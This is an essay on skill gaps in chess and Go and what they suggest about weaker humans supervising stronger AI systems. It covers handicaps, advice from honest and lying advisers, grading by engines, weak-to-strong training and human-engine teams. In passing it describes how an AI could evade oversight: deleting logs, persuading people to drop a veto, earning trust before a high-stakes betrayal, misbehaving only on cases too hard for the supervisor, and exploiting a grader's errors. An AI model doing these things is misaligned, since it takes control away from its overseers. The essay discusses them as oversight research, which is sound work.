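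Titotal was replying to an argument that humans could not defeat a superintelligent AI, just as an amateur could not defeat a grandmaster. Titotal answers that the amateur can win with an extra queen, so people might defeat a hostile AI if they discovered it early enough to keep a large advantage in resources. Titotal concedes that the experiment shows very little about what would count as a queen in such a conflict, where secrecy, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side.

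In comments on the forum LessWrong, readers of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* raised a more specific objection. Stockfish chooses its moves assuming that the opponent will reply perfectly. When it starts without a queen, every line of play loses against perfect replies, so this assumption does little to steer it toward lines where a human is likely to make a mistake.

In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Kaufman gives an example of how the best move against a perfect opponent can differ from the best move against a human. A player in trouble can either give up a rook or allow a checkmate that the opponent can force only by finding a brilliant sacrifice. Giving up the rook is better against a perfect opponent because it at least delays defeat. Against a human, even a grandmaster, the player has a better chance allowing the checkmate, because the opponent may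 well miss it, while losing the rook would almost certainly lose the game.

The Leela team built its odds versions to take such chances. They trained the neural network further on knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The new version scored 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move. Komodo Dragon, a strong conventional engine, had scored 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three earlier matches against grandmasters at the same odds.

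Two matches in 2024 against grandmasters with nearly identical ratings allow a similar comparison. David Navara faced Leela's general network, with settings adjusted for a weaker opponent, and scored 75% in the six games at three minutes plus two seconds per move. Awonder Liang faced the specialised network and scored 20% in ten games at the same speed. According to Leela Chess Zero, other top grandmasters who then tried the specialised network had results similar to Liang's.

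The specialised versions also avoid even exchanges, the reverse of titotal's method. Kaufman reasons that being behind nine to eight is better than being behind five to four.

Changing how the engine searches brought a further gain. Leela normally uses a tree search that examines promising moves more often, for both sides, so a longer search predicts better replies from the opponent. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) shows that in odds games, this makes the engine play worse when it searches beyond a certain point.

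Joshi's alternative works normally for the engine's own moves. For the opponent's moves, it searches normally only up to a fixed number of visits to a position. It then freezes the proportions in which the search has tried each reply, and from there on picks replies at random in those proportions. The imagined opponent keeps making mistakes at the same rate while the engine looks deeper for ways to exploit them. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

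| Positions searched per move | Wins, normal search | Wins, Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Against humans online, the change added about 150 rating points to Leela's odds versions.

With these improvements, titotal's result largely no longer holds. In March 2025 Kaufman estimated that a typical player would need a rating between 2300 and 2400 to break even against Leela at queen odds, with five minutes plus three seconds per move. Titotal, rated 1100, had beaten Stockfish in nine games out of ten with the same handicap. The break-even rating at queen odds therefore differs by more than 1,200 points between the two engines. Titotal's games were probably slower, but even if that explains 600 points of the difference, as in the rook-odds comparison, another 600 remain.

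Both engines are far stronger than any human on equal terms, so a general rating would not have predicted this difference. The program that defeated KataGo with a ring of stones was even more specialized, because it trained against KataGo in particular.

### Stones in Go

In Go, a difference of one amateur rank corresponds to one handicap stone. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upward, so a 2-dan player gives a 3-kyu player four stones.

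European ratings follow the same scale. Each rank covers 100 points, and an average 6-kyu player is rated 1500, according to the Irish Go Association's *Ranking System*. The European Go Database includes handicap games in its ratings partly to keep points consistent with ranks. Australia uses a variant of the European method that shifts a player's rating by 100 points per handicap stone and ignores games with more than six stones, according to the Australian Go Association's *AGAGoR Ratings Overview*.

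These points are not Elo points, because 100 of them mean different things at different levels. The European Go Federation revised its formula in April 2021 after finding that ratings had been drifting downward, as *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020* (2021) records. The current version is

stronger player's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + ((3300 − stronger rating) / (3300 − weaker rating))^7)

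for a game without a handicap. The table applies it to players one rank apart and converts the result to Elo points.

| Players | Stronger player's chance | Equivalent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu and 19 kyu | 56% | 39 |
| 6 kyu and 5 kyu | 60% | 70 |
| 1 kyu and 1 dan | 64% | 97 |
| 6 dan and 7 dan | 75% | 187 |

As with a piece handicap in chess, a one-stone handicap in Go nearly always affects the result less between beginners than between experts. Beginners make large mistakes that swing the game back and forth.

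Other systems agree on the direction but not on the size. According to its *Rating System Math*, the online server KGS assumes that the chance of winning is a logistic function of the rank difference. Labelle converts its settings to 148 Elo points per stone for players of 5 kyu or weaker and 226 for those of 2 dan or stronger. The American Go Association used about 270 at all ranks, which Labelle considers clearly too high for weak players. Labelle also found that the older European curve rose too little with rank to match the federation's own results.

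A stone may be worth even more among professionals. Labelle extrapolates a value of about 300 Elo points per stone from the effect of the points that the second player receives as compensation.

Programs can give professionals only a few stones. In the comments on titotal's post, one reader estimated that the world's best players need three or four stones for an even game with KataGo. KataGo's main developer thought two was closer at tournament speeds, though three or four might be right for weaker professionals or very fast games. Wang and colleagues placed KataGo more than 600 Elo points above the best human. If two stones offset that gap, each is worth at least 300 points, which is in line with Labelle's figure, though both numbers are rough. Under the European formula, a 6-kyu player would need seven stones to offset a 600-point gap, which corresponds to a 2-dan opponent.

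KataGo has had little training in exploiting weaker players. In some of its training games, one side searches up to eight times as much as the other and both sides receive this difference as an input, so the stronger side learns to seek positions where a shallow search goes wrong. But these games don't teach it which mistakes humans typically make. KataGo's developer believes that top human players do better than KataGo when giving more than six handicap stones to a much weaker player, even though KataGo would beat them in an even game.

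Perfect play sets a limit on how large a handicap anyone could need. Labelle cites a common estimate that perfect play in Go is only about three ranks above the best professionals. If so, four stones would protect a top professional from any opponent. Such estimates deserve some caution, since expectations in chess have changed quickly. Kaufman recalled in 2025 that giving a knight to ordinary grandmasters in slow games had seemed an impossible goal ten years earlier.

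### What a supervisor's advantages might be worth

A log, a veto and extra time all resemble a handicap because they improve the supervisor's position without making the supervisor more skilled. Extra time is the closest match. In chess it was worth hundreds of rating points, but the engine had to wait while the human thought. A supervisor gets the same benefit only if the system's actions can wait for approval. If the supervisor has to keep up with a system that acts continuously, the faster side has the advantage.

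How much a log helps a supervisor probably depends on the supervisor's skill. A complete record of a program's changes to a codebase helps an experienced engineer much more than someone who can't read code, just as an extra knight helps a master more than a beginner. If so, measurements made with expert supervisors would overstate how much the same log helps weaker ones.

A veto also has to be usable early enough. If a supervisor can stop an action only after reading a weekly summary, the veto is a real advantage but, like titotal's extra rook, it becomes usable only after the damage is done.

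The contrast between Stockfish and Leela is probably the most important result for anyone testing such safeguards. A given set of logs and vetoes may make it easy to supervise a system that just does its task well, but an equally capable system trained to exploit the supervisor's typical mistakes could need a much larger handicap. Tests with the first kind of system would therefore overstate how well the safeguards work against the second.

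The rules of chess also enforce the handicap, because Leela can win material back only through legal moves. An AI system might undo its handicap by deleting a log or persuading someone to remove a veto. The games measure whether the weaker side can win, so they don't directly show how much the same advantage would improve detection.

Nobody appears to have measured how many rating points a log, a veto or an extra hour is worth to a supervisor. Measuring this would require testing the same supervisors against systems of different strengths, with and without each advantage, to find how far it moves the break-even point. Until then, there is no basis for adding the 200 points between a knight and a rook, or the 600 between blitz and classical chess, to a supervisor's rating.

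## How well weaker players judge the moves and advice of stronger ones

Ratings and handicaps describe how often a weaker player wins, but a supervisor more often has to decide whether a stronger party is right, as a chess player does when a coach or an engine recommends a move. Researchers have studied how people use such advice, but research on comparable questions about artificial chess players is less developed, according to the survey *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026). Most of the evidence on judging in chess therefore comes from humans.

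### Advice from an honest expert

Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, tested 102 players at chess tournaments in Lebanon in the summer of 2023. Each player evaluated 20 positions from past games, choosing whether White or Black was ahead and whether the lead was 0.7 or 2.4 pawns. An engine's evaluation counted as the correct answer. Players had eight minutes for a set of ten. They then saw an adviser's answers to the same ten and had four minutes to revise their own. One answer, drawn at random, earned the player $10 if it was correct.

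Every player received one set of answers from a strong adviser and one from a weak adviser. The strong adviser was an international master rated 2335, who got 75% of the positions right. The weak adviser was an unrated casual player who got 15% right, less than the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers told 54 players which adviser was which. They told the other 48 only that each set was equally likely to come from either adviser.

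The researchers split the players into two equal groups by rating. The players in the higher group had official ratings, which averaged about 1490, and most of those in the lower group were unrated.

| With the strong adviser | Higher-rated group | Lower-rated group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before advice | 41.2% | 32.9% |
| Correct after advice | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Gain, in percentage points | 9.6 | 9.6 |
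| Further gain missed, in percentage points | 22.0 | 30.0 |
| Share of the available gain captured | 30% | 24% |

The missed gain is the extra improvement players would have made by accepting advice whenever the adviser's average accuracy was higher than their own. Under that rule, both groups would have reached about 73%, close to the adviser's 75%. The higher group could therefore have gained 31.6 points and the lower group 39.6, but each gained only 9.6. Bouacida and colleagues devised the rule after seeing how little advice players took, so it wasn't part of their registered plan. It also assumes that players know their own accuracy and the adviser's.

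A player rated 1490 would expect to score less than 1% of the points in games against one rated 2335. But the higher-rated group evaluated 41% of positions correctly on their own, compared with the adviser's 75%. Guessing would get 25% right, so their advantage over guessing was about a third of the adviser's. This rough comparison rests on one adviser and 20 positions, but it suggests that as rating falls, the ability to evaluate a position declines much more slowly than the chance of winning.

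Players often kept their own answers even when they knew the adviser was far stronger. When they disagreed with the strong adviser, the lower-rated group kept their original answer 47% of the time and the higher-rated group 53%. With the weak adviser, these figures rose to 79% and 84%, and the players were right to be more stubborn. A supervisor who behaved this way would override a strong and honest system far too often.

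Players who were not told who the adviser was showed no sign of telling good advice from bad. After adjusting for the position and the player's rating, they changed their answers only about 2 percentage points more often with the strong adviser than with the weak one, a difference that chance could easily explain. When players knew who the adviser was, the difference was about 19 points. The players were therefore relying on the adviser's rating and got almost no guidance from the advice itself.

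This is probably because these players could compare the advice only with their own answers. Before seeing any advice, the higher-rated group had matched the strong adviser's answer on 42% of positions and the weak adviser's on 27%. In a set of ten positions, that is about four matches compared with three, which is too small a difference to show which adviser is stronger. The lower-rated group's figures were 34% and 28%. Disagreement with an adviser is good evidence against that adviser only when the player is fairly accurate.

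When players couldn't tell the two advisers apart, many would have done better to follow all the advice, because the advisers averaged 45% correct, more than either group scored alone. But when these players disagreed with an adviser, the lower-rated group kept their own answers 64% of the time and the higher-rated group did so 80% of the time.

The researchers could not determine why players were so reluctant. The players may have been overconfident. They may also have wanted control, but those who said in a questionnaire that they liked being in control were no more likely to keep their answers. Writing down an answer first may also make people attached to it.

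The advisers gave answers but no reasons that a player could check. Adding reasons may not help much if the player can't follow them. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that the sequences of moves behind an engine's evaluation are often more than most players, especially non-experts, can work through. Chess players also regard engine analysis as the gold standard, so they might accept more advice from an engine than they did from a human master.

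### Advisers that may be lying

Both advisers in Lebanon were trying to give correct advice. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment in which the adviser may be trying to make the player lose. The adviser is an oracle, an AI system that can act on the world only by sending messages. Before each game, a random draw gives the player a friendly or a deceptive oracle. The player knows the odds but not the result. Both oracles are much stronger than the player and the opponent.

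Whether it pays to follow an oracle blindly depends on how well the player would do alone. Suppose the player wins with probability w without advice, f when always following a friendly oracle, and d when always following a deceptive one. Blind obedience then helps if

chance that the oracle is friendly > (w − d) / (f − d)

In an invented example, a player who blindly follows an oracle's advice has a 95% chance of winning if the oracle is friendly and a 5% chance if it isn't. A player with an even chance of winning alone should follow blindly only if the oracle is friendly more than half the time. A player in a nearly lost position, with a 10% chance, should do so even if the oracle is friendly only 6% of the time, because bad advice would lower that chance by only five percentage points.

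Miller and colleagues point out that following advice in a hopeless position does not show whether a player can judge it. They therefore want the odds set so that always ignoring the advice beats always following it. Any player who still gains from the advice must be telling some good suggestions from bad ones.

The experimenters mainly want to measure the lowest probability of a friendly oracle at which a player stops ignoring its advice. A player who listens only when at least 40% of oracles are friendly is worse off than one who can already benefit at 20%. To check whether the player is really listening, the experimenters could have the player choose a move before seeing the advice, then allow only that move or one the oracle proposed. The Lebanon experiment used a similar sequence.

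The player, the two oracles and the opponent would all be programs at first, though humans could take the player's place later. The programs would learn through repeated play, like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess from the rules alone. The opponent would train separately so that it didn't learn to exploit the presence of an oracle. The paper is a proposal and reports no results, but it gives several reasons why such advice is hard to use.

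One simplified game shows how an oracle can earn trust. A player opens two of many doors, and the oracle suggests a door before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle points to the great prize first, but a deceptive one won't, because it would lose more by giving that prize away than it could regain on the second door. A player who finds the great prize can therefore trust the next suggestion.

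Now suppose that one door hides a trap that works only if the player opens that door second, and that the trap does far more harm than the great prize does good. A deceptive oracle will let the player have the prize in order to lead them to the trap. Since it can copy anything a friendly oracle does on the first turn, good advice on that turn no longer proves that the oracle is friendly. For a supervisor, a long record of good behaviour on small matters is likewise weak evidence about a decision with much higher stakes.

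Deceiving a player is harder in a real chess game than in the door game. A deceptive oracle has to steer toward positions where a losing move looks good to a human, and if the player notices the trap in time, the oracle loses its influence. If it gives too much good advice first, the player may reach a position they can win without further help. The best move can look strange to a weaker player, so a friendly oracle may do more good by suggesting a slightly worse move that the player can understand.

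### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about AI, suggested a similar test with human advisers, in which a weak player gets advice from three stronger players, two of whom are lying. Zane, a member of the forum LessWrong, organised only two games and describes the first in *Deception Chess* (2023).

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
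| Weak player | About 800–900 | New to chess |
| Advisers, one honest and two lying | About 1500–1600 | About 1900 |
| Opponent (a chess program) | About 1200–1300 | Listed as 1400, probably too high |
| Result for the weak player | Won | Lost |
| Weak player's view of the advisers afterwards | 70% confident that a liar was the honest one | Identified both liars |

The first game's ratings are Zane's estimates on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the second game's come from Chess.com, so they can't be compared directly. Each game allowed three hours in total, and the players discussed the moves in a group chat.

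Given the estimated ratings, the player would have expected to score about 9% of the points in the first game without help. The player focused more on judging each suggested move than on working out who was lying. The player treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good, but avoided moves that looked risky even when most advisers recommended them. The player recognised many suggested moves as good but would not have thought of them, so judging moves felt much easier than finding them.

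That caution also led the player to reject good advice. Late in the game, the honest adviser proposed giving up a pawn to reach a simpler winning position. Everyone was suspicious of the sacrifice, so the player chose another move.

One of the liars planned to give honest advice until the player trusted him, then betray that trust. The player did end up thinking him the most likely to be honest, but the opposing program played so badly that the game was effectively over before he could do much damage. Miller and colleagues describe this danger for an oracle that gives too much good advice.

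The lying adviser even saved the player by accident. At move 21, he invented a worry that the queen might be trapped, to talk the player out of what he believed was the best move. Engine analysis later showed that the worry was justified and that the move, which the honest adviser had supported, could have lost the game. The liar misjudged the move because he wasn't much better at chess than the honest adviser's other critics. A much stronger deceiver would be less likely to make that mistake.

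In the second game, the player sometimes misunderstood chess notation and once made the wrong move because of it. The advisers could discuss only a move or two ahead before the player lost track, so they argued mostly about general strategy. That made it harder for the honest adviser to show why a suggestion was bad. At move 22, a dishonest adviser suggested capturing a rook, which would let the opponent take the player's queen. The honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder, but time was running out and the player captured the rook at once.

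Afterwards the player was sure that this adviser had been lying. The player had thought there was only one liar, but when told there were two, correctly identified the other with 90% confidence. So the loser of the second game had judged the advisers correctly, although the winner of the first had not. Knowing who is lying doesn't help if the player learns it too late or has no time to use it, and a player can sometimes win without it by judging the moves.

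One win and one loss are compatible with almost any true chance of winning, from about 1% to 99%. The games also can't show the effect of the skill gap, because the second player was a beginner with less time to spare and trouble with the notation. A useful test would need many games, including some with no advice and some with only honest advice. Zane found the first result encouraging but doubted it would hold for a much larger skill gap, and the player agreed.

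An informal exercise on the same forum that November gave players a single position and two advisers, one of whom was lying. A stronger player wrote the arguments for both. One participant, who guessed his own strength at about 1450 on Chess.com, questioned both advisers at length and decided with 75% confidence to trust the liar. The recommended move turned a two-pawn advantage into a two-pawn disadvantage. He had prepared several questions to catch a liar, but none concerned the reply that refuted the move. Even after seeing the engine's analysis six moves deep, he couldn't tell why the other side was winning.

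The same participant had failed on an earlier position for a different reason. He at first favoured the honest adviser, then became suspicious when the explanation included moves he couldn't follow, and switched to the liar. This is one person's experience with two positions, but it illustrates why an honest expert may have trouble convincing a much weaker judge.

### Grading stronger players over many moves

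A weak judge can do much better when grading a player's overall strength. In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the chess program Crafty to compare 14 world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik, in world championship matches played between 1886 and 2006. For each move, they subtracted Crafty's evaluation of the move played from its evaluation of the move it preferred. A champion's score was the average difference, with lower scores being better. José Raúl Capablanca came first and Steinitz last.

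Critics objected that Crafty's rating was only about 2620, below that of many of the players it was grading. In response, Guid, Perez and Bratko weakened the program further in 2008. They limited its search to between 2 and 12 half-moves (moves by one side) and checked whether its ranking of the players changed. Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz, whose scores stood out most, kept their relative places at every depth. In repeated random samples of 500 positions, Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth.

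*Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, by Guid and Bratko, then describes repeating the analysis with three stronger programs. All three ranked Capablanca above Euwe and Euwe above Steinitz. Rankings of players with similar scores were less stable. Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov above Garry Kasparov, but the much stronger Rybka 3 reversed them and also gave Bobby Fischer a significantly better score. *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, a draft on Kenneth Regan's website, calls Crafty's ability to rank these players counterintuitive and in need of justification, and notes that the ranking changed with search depth.

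The same programs disagreed about individual positions. Guid and Bratko had ten program versions search 12 half-moves ahead from one position in a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca. The programs' evaluations ranged from 0.35 pawns in one side's favour to 0.20 in the other's, so they didn't agree on which side was ahead.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, turned this kind of grading into an estimate on the Elo scale. They used Rybka 3 at a search depth where, going by estimates from Kaufman, who also helped to design this program, it would play at about 2650 to 2700. Their model takes the engine's evaluations of all reasonable moves in a position and gives the probability that a player of a certain strength will choose each one:

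probability of a move = (probability of the best move)^(1/y), where y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

Here δ is how much worse the move is than the best one, in pawns, scaled down when one side is already far ahead. The other two numbers, s and c, describe the player. A small s means the player notices small differences between moves, and a large c means the player avoids bad moves more consistently. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, which fixes the probability of the best move.

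The fitted values are s = 0.080 and c = 0.513 for players rated 2700, and s = 0.168 and c = 0.436 for players rated 1600. In the model, if an even position has only two reasonable moves and one is a fifth of a pawn worse, a 2700 player chooses the better move 74% of the time and a 1600 player 67%. If the worse move is a full pawn worse, the rates are 90% and 79%. Even a gap of 1,100 points therefore makes little difference to a single choice, so seeing one good move barely helps to tell the two players apart.

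The difference becomes clear only over many moves. Regan and Haworth measured it in games from 2006 to 2009 between players of nearly equal rating:

| Players' rating | Moves matching the engine's first choice | Average error per move, in scaled pawns |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2100 | 47.7% | 0.102 |
| 1800 | 45.4% | 0.122 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

Based on matching moves alone, distinguishing a 2700 player from a 1600 player with reasonable confidence takes roughly 110 moves from each, or about four games at 30 important decisions per game. Distinguishing 2700 from 2600, where the match rate is 54.2%, takes about 4,500 moves from each, or 150 games.

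Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, applied the method to players and tournaments throughout chess history, and the estimates become more precise as the number of moves grows:

| Games analysed | Moves | Estimated rating | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augustus Mongredien's match against Paul Morphy, 1859 | 133 | 1194 | 557–1831 |
| Capablanca's world championship match, 1921 | 431 | 2808 | 2683–2932 |
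| 21 elite tournaments, 1996–2012 | 51,962 | 2742 | 2727–2756 |

Regan suggests that the true ranges are about 1.4 times as wide. The players in the 21 tournaments had an average official rating of 2760, only 18 points above the estimate. That average was probably also above the strength of the engine that graded them. Estimates for single tournaments were much less accurate, ranging from 154 points too low to 115 too high. Regan has also used this method on games by centaurs, teams of humans and engines.

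Averages are more reliable than single judgments because a grader's random errors cancel. If an engine's evaluation of each position is off by about 0.2 pawns in either direction, its average error over 500 independent positions is about 0.009 pawns. An error that affects all players equally also cancels in a comparison of two players. For example, an engine that undervalues a certain kind of sacrifice may mark both players down by the same amount.

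Grading more moves doesn't average out errors linked to one player's style. Capablanca preferred simple positions, where the best move is easier to find, so his score partly reflects the kind of games he played. Guid and Bratko warn readers to interpret it in that light. The champions also weren't playing to score well with Crafty, but a system trained to score well with a particular grader could learn to make moves that the grader overvalues, which would make its average score misleadingly good.

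A supervisor who has to approve one important move can't average out an error, such as misjudging the position by half a pawn, over many positions. A single move can also decide a game, as the capture at move 22 did in the second game of Deception Chess.

Such a move would barely change a player's average error. One five-pawn blunder among 5,000 otherwise perfect moves adds at most 0.001 pawns to the average. The difference in average error between players rated 2600 and 2700 is about eight times as large. A weak supervisor may therefore be able to tell which of two systems is generally better, or whether a system is getting worse, but still miss the single action that matters most.

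### Difficult positions

Whether a player makes a mistake also depends on the position. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied this using positions with no more than six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. This let them identify blunders without relying on an imperfect grader. They defined a blunder as any move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, and used the share of legal moves that are blunders as a simple measure of a position's difficulty.

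This share predicted whether a player would blunder much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock did. Stronger players usually blundered less often than weaker ones in the same position, but the researchers also found positions where they blundered more often. In such positions, a principle that good players have learned may lead them to the wrong move.

Difficulty matters in the same way when players evaluate positions. In Lebanon, positions that were hard for the lower-rated group were generally hard for the higher-rated group too. How often players followed an adviser they disagreed with had no clear connection to how hard the position was, even though they would have gained most from relying more on advice where their own judgment was worst.

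A supervisor's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the hardest cases. A deceptive system could exploit this by behaving well on easy cases and misbehaving only on hard ones. An honest system might unintentionally make the problem worse, since stronger players often win by steering the game into complicated positions.

A supervisor's rating could still be useful if researchers reported it with the difficulty of the cases. Difficulty was easy to measure in the Anderson study because the result of perfect play was known. Most of the work that AI systems do has no similar answer key, so the supervisor may not know which cases are hard.

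### Training a strong model on a weak model's judgments

Supervisors of AI systems use their judgments to train the systems as well as to approve single actions. In training, a supervisor marks answers as good or bad, and the system learns from the marks. If the supervisor is weaker than the system, some marks will be wrong, and the system might learn to repeat the mistakes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, partly with chess puzzles. They trained a small language model on puzzles with correct solutions and had it answer new ones. They then trained one copy of a larger model on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones, and another copy on correct answers for comparison. Newer models have long since surpassed the GPT-4 family models they used, but the design is still a clear way to measure how well a strong system can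 learn from a weak one.

The result is a percentage called the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct answers − weak supervisor's accuracy)

In an invented example, the small model solves 30% of the puzzles, and the large model solves 70% after training on correct answers. If the large model solves 46% after training on the small model's answers, it has recovered 16 of the 40 percentage points between those two scores, or 40% of the gap. If it copied the small model perfectly, mistakes included, it would solve 30% and recover none of the gap.

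On chess puzzles, students only a little larger than their supervisor recovered more than 40% of the performance gap, while students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share, and in some cases their accuracy may have fallen. On a range of language tasks, however, larger students recovered a larger share.

The chess result is therefore a reason not to generalise from one kind of task. It also can't be converted into rating points, because Burns and colleagues measured the gap by the computing power used to train the models. The supervisors made unintentional errors on puzzles with a single correct solution, and the student model had no incentive to mislead anyone.

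Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) later clarified why a student can do better than its supervisor. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they proved that for certain regression problems, in which a model predicts a number, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it still disagrees with the supervisor's labels after training. The student improves because it already understands the problem too well to easily reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, so a student that could imitate every mistake would lose this protection.

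In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave a strong model a second goal that conflicted with the one it was supposed to learn from a weak model. In all of their settings, the strong model behaved well on cases the weak model understood and badly on cases it didn't. This problem tended to get worse as the gap in ability grew, and training through a model of intermediate strength only partly reduced it.

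## When a weaker human partner improves on a chess engine

A supervisor who judges a stronger player's moves may also replace some of them. Suppose an engine picks a move in every position and a human partner sometimes substitutes another. The effect on the team is

change in accuracy = override rate × (human's hit rate − engine's hit rate)

The override rate is the share of all positions in which the human steps in. Each player's hit rate is the share of those positions in which that player's choice is right. The formula doesn't include either player's overall accuracy, so a much weaker partner can still help.

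In an invented example, an engine finds the right move in 900 of 1,000 positions, and its human partner would find it in only 600. The partner knows that the engine misjudges one kind of blocked position and overrides the engine only there, 20 times. In those 20 positions the engine is right 6 times and the partner 12 times, so the team finds 906 right moves. If the same partner instead overrides every move that looks wrong, 200 in all, the engine is right in 140 of those positions and the partner in 50. The team then finds 810 right moves, an accuracy of 81%, compared with 90% for the engine alone.

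If each position has only one right move, the partner and the engine can't both be right when they disagree, so overriding the engine can help only if it is wrong in more than half of the positions where the partner overrides it. The engine's error rate also limits the gain. If the engine is right 99% of the time, the partner can add at most one percentage point to its accuracy but can take away far more. The tournament players in Lebanon who kept their own answers against a much stronger adviser lost accuracy this way.

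Some moves matter much more than others. Replacing the hit rates with the expected scores after each player's move gives the effect on results instead of accuracy.

### From León to the freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, proposed that players use engines openly during a game, and tried it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. Each had a computer with an engine of his choice and a database of a few million games. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers (also reported in Hartston 1998, *Chess*). With computers they drew 3–3, winning two games each. According to The Independent, Kasparov then won a five-minute play-off.

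In a 2010 essay, Kasparov wrote that the engines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Either player could check an idea for blunders, so strategy and new opening ideas decided the games. His explanation is plausible, but ten games are too few to rule out chance. No engine played alone in León, so the match can't show whether a human with an engine was stronger than the engine alone.

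The server Playchess later hosted "freestyle" chess tournaments, which anyone could enter with any mixture of people and programs. A team in which a human made the final choice became known as a centaur. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of these events, known as the PAL/CSS tournaments, between 2005 and 2008.

Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament using chess engines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) lists their US ratings as 1685 and 1398. Four days before their win, with the last rounds still to be played, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) had tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet. In the final, the amateurs beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had his own engines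 and a colleague rated above 2600, by 2.5 to 1.5. Some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher than they were. Under the Elo formula, the amateurs would have been expected to score about 0.3% of the points against such players without engines.

The winners describe their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They ran several engines on three ordinary computers. For each move they listed candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from moves the engines agreed on. They each analysed different lines and compared the promising ones across engines, mainly Shredder and Fritz. They said one of their strengths was knowing in detail how each engine evaluated certain types of positions. Stephen had tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of games on the server.

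Most of the pair's work was choosing between engines, but at least once they went against nearly all of them. At move 23 of that game, almost every engine rated a quiet pawn move best. The pair moved the queen instead, because they thought this would force Dobrov to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. A few moves later Fritz still rated Dobrov's position slightly better, but the pair went on to win. Nobody played out the alternative, so the game doesn't show that the queen move was better. The pair also admitted that in very complex positions they often ran out of time to work through what the engines showed them, and that they nearly lost a game in an earlier match because of this.

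Kasparov concluded that weak players with machines and a better process had beaten strong players with machines and a worse one. The final is thin evidence for this, since it was three draws and one win. But the amateurs had also come through a qualifier and several earlier rounds, and ChessBase reported in 2008 that Cramton had qualified for the final of the eighth event. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. In a 2022 analysis, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch compared players' results in ordinary tournaments with their results as centaurs and found no correspondence.

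Kasparov drew two matches against leading programs in 2003, so a top grandmaster who improved on an engine in 2005 was not far below it in strength. Cramton and Stephen are better evidence about large gaps between humans and engines, though they had spent years learning where particular programs went wrong.

A 32-processor machine playing without a human partner finished first among the 112 participants in the qualifying stage of the sixth event, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

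### Comparing centaurs with engines playing alone

Tournament results are weak evidence of how good the moves were. In the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan graded the moves themselves, using the approach that he and others had applied to human champions. An earlier version of the study used the engine Rybka 3 as the grader, which might have favoured centaurs because many of them had played with earlier versions of Rybka. Regan therefore repeated the work in 2013 with the newly released Stockfish 4.

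The data included 850 performances of at least 100 moves each by freestyle players in the eight events. For comparison, Regan took 849 performances by engines alone from the same years. Half came from international computer championships and half from long matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines. Regan divided the CEGT matches into ten-game blocks.

Ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's first choice, centaurs took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. If centaurs and engines had played equally well, each would have taken about half. Centaurs kept their lead when Regan added engines from the next five years. But ranked by average error per move, they took slightly fewer than half of the top places.

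The two measures can rank players differently because one counts how often a player departs from the grader's choice and the other also counts how much each departure loses. In an invented example, a centaur matches the grader on 60% of moves and loses 0.10 pawns on each of the others, for an average error of 0.040. An engine that matches on 55% and loses 0.08 on each of the others has a lower average error, 0.036. The human partners may have agreed with the later engine more often but made larger mistakes when they didn't.

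Thinking time is another possible cause. Regan traces the result to the CEGT matches, whose engines also had smaller errors than the engines in the championships. CEGT gave each engine 120 minutes for its first 40 moves, while the freestyle events allowed the equivalent of 70 to 110 minutes. The study also compares whole teams, and a centaur might run several engines on several computers. Comparing the engines' output could raise agreement with a later engine even if the human contributed nothing else. The high match rate is good evidence that the teams' play was unusual for its time, but it can't be credited to human judgment alone.

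### Correspondence chess

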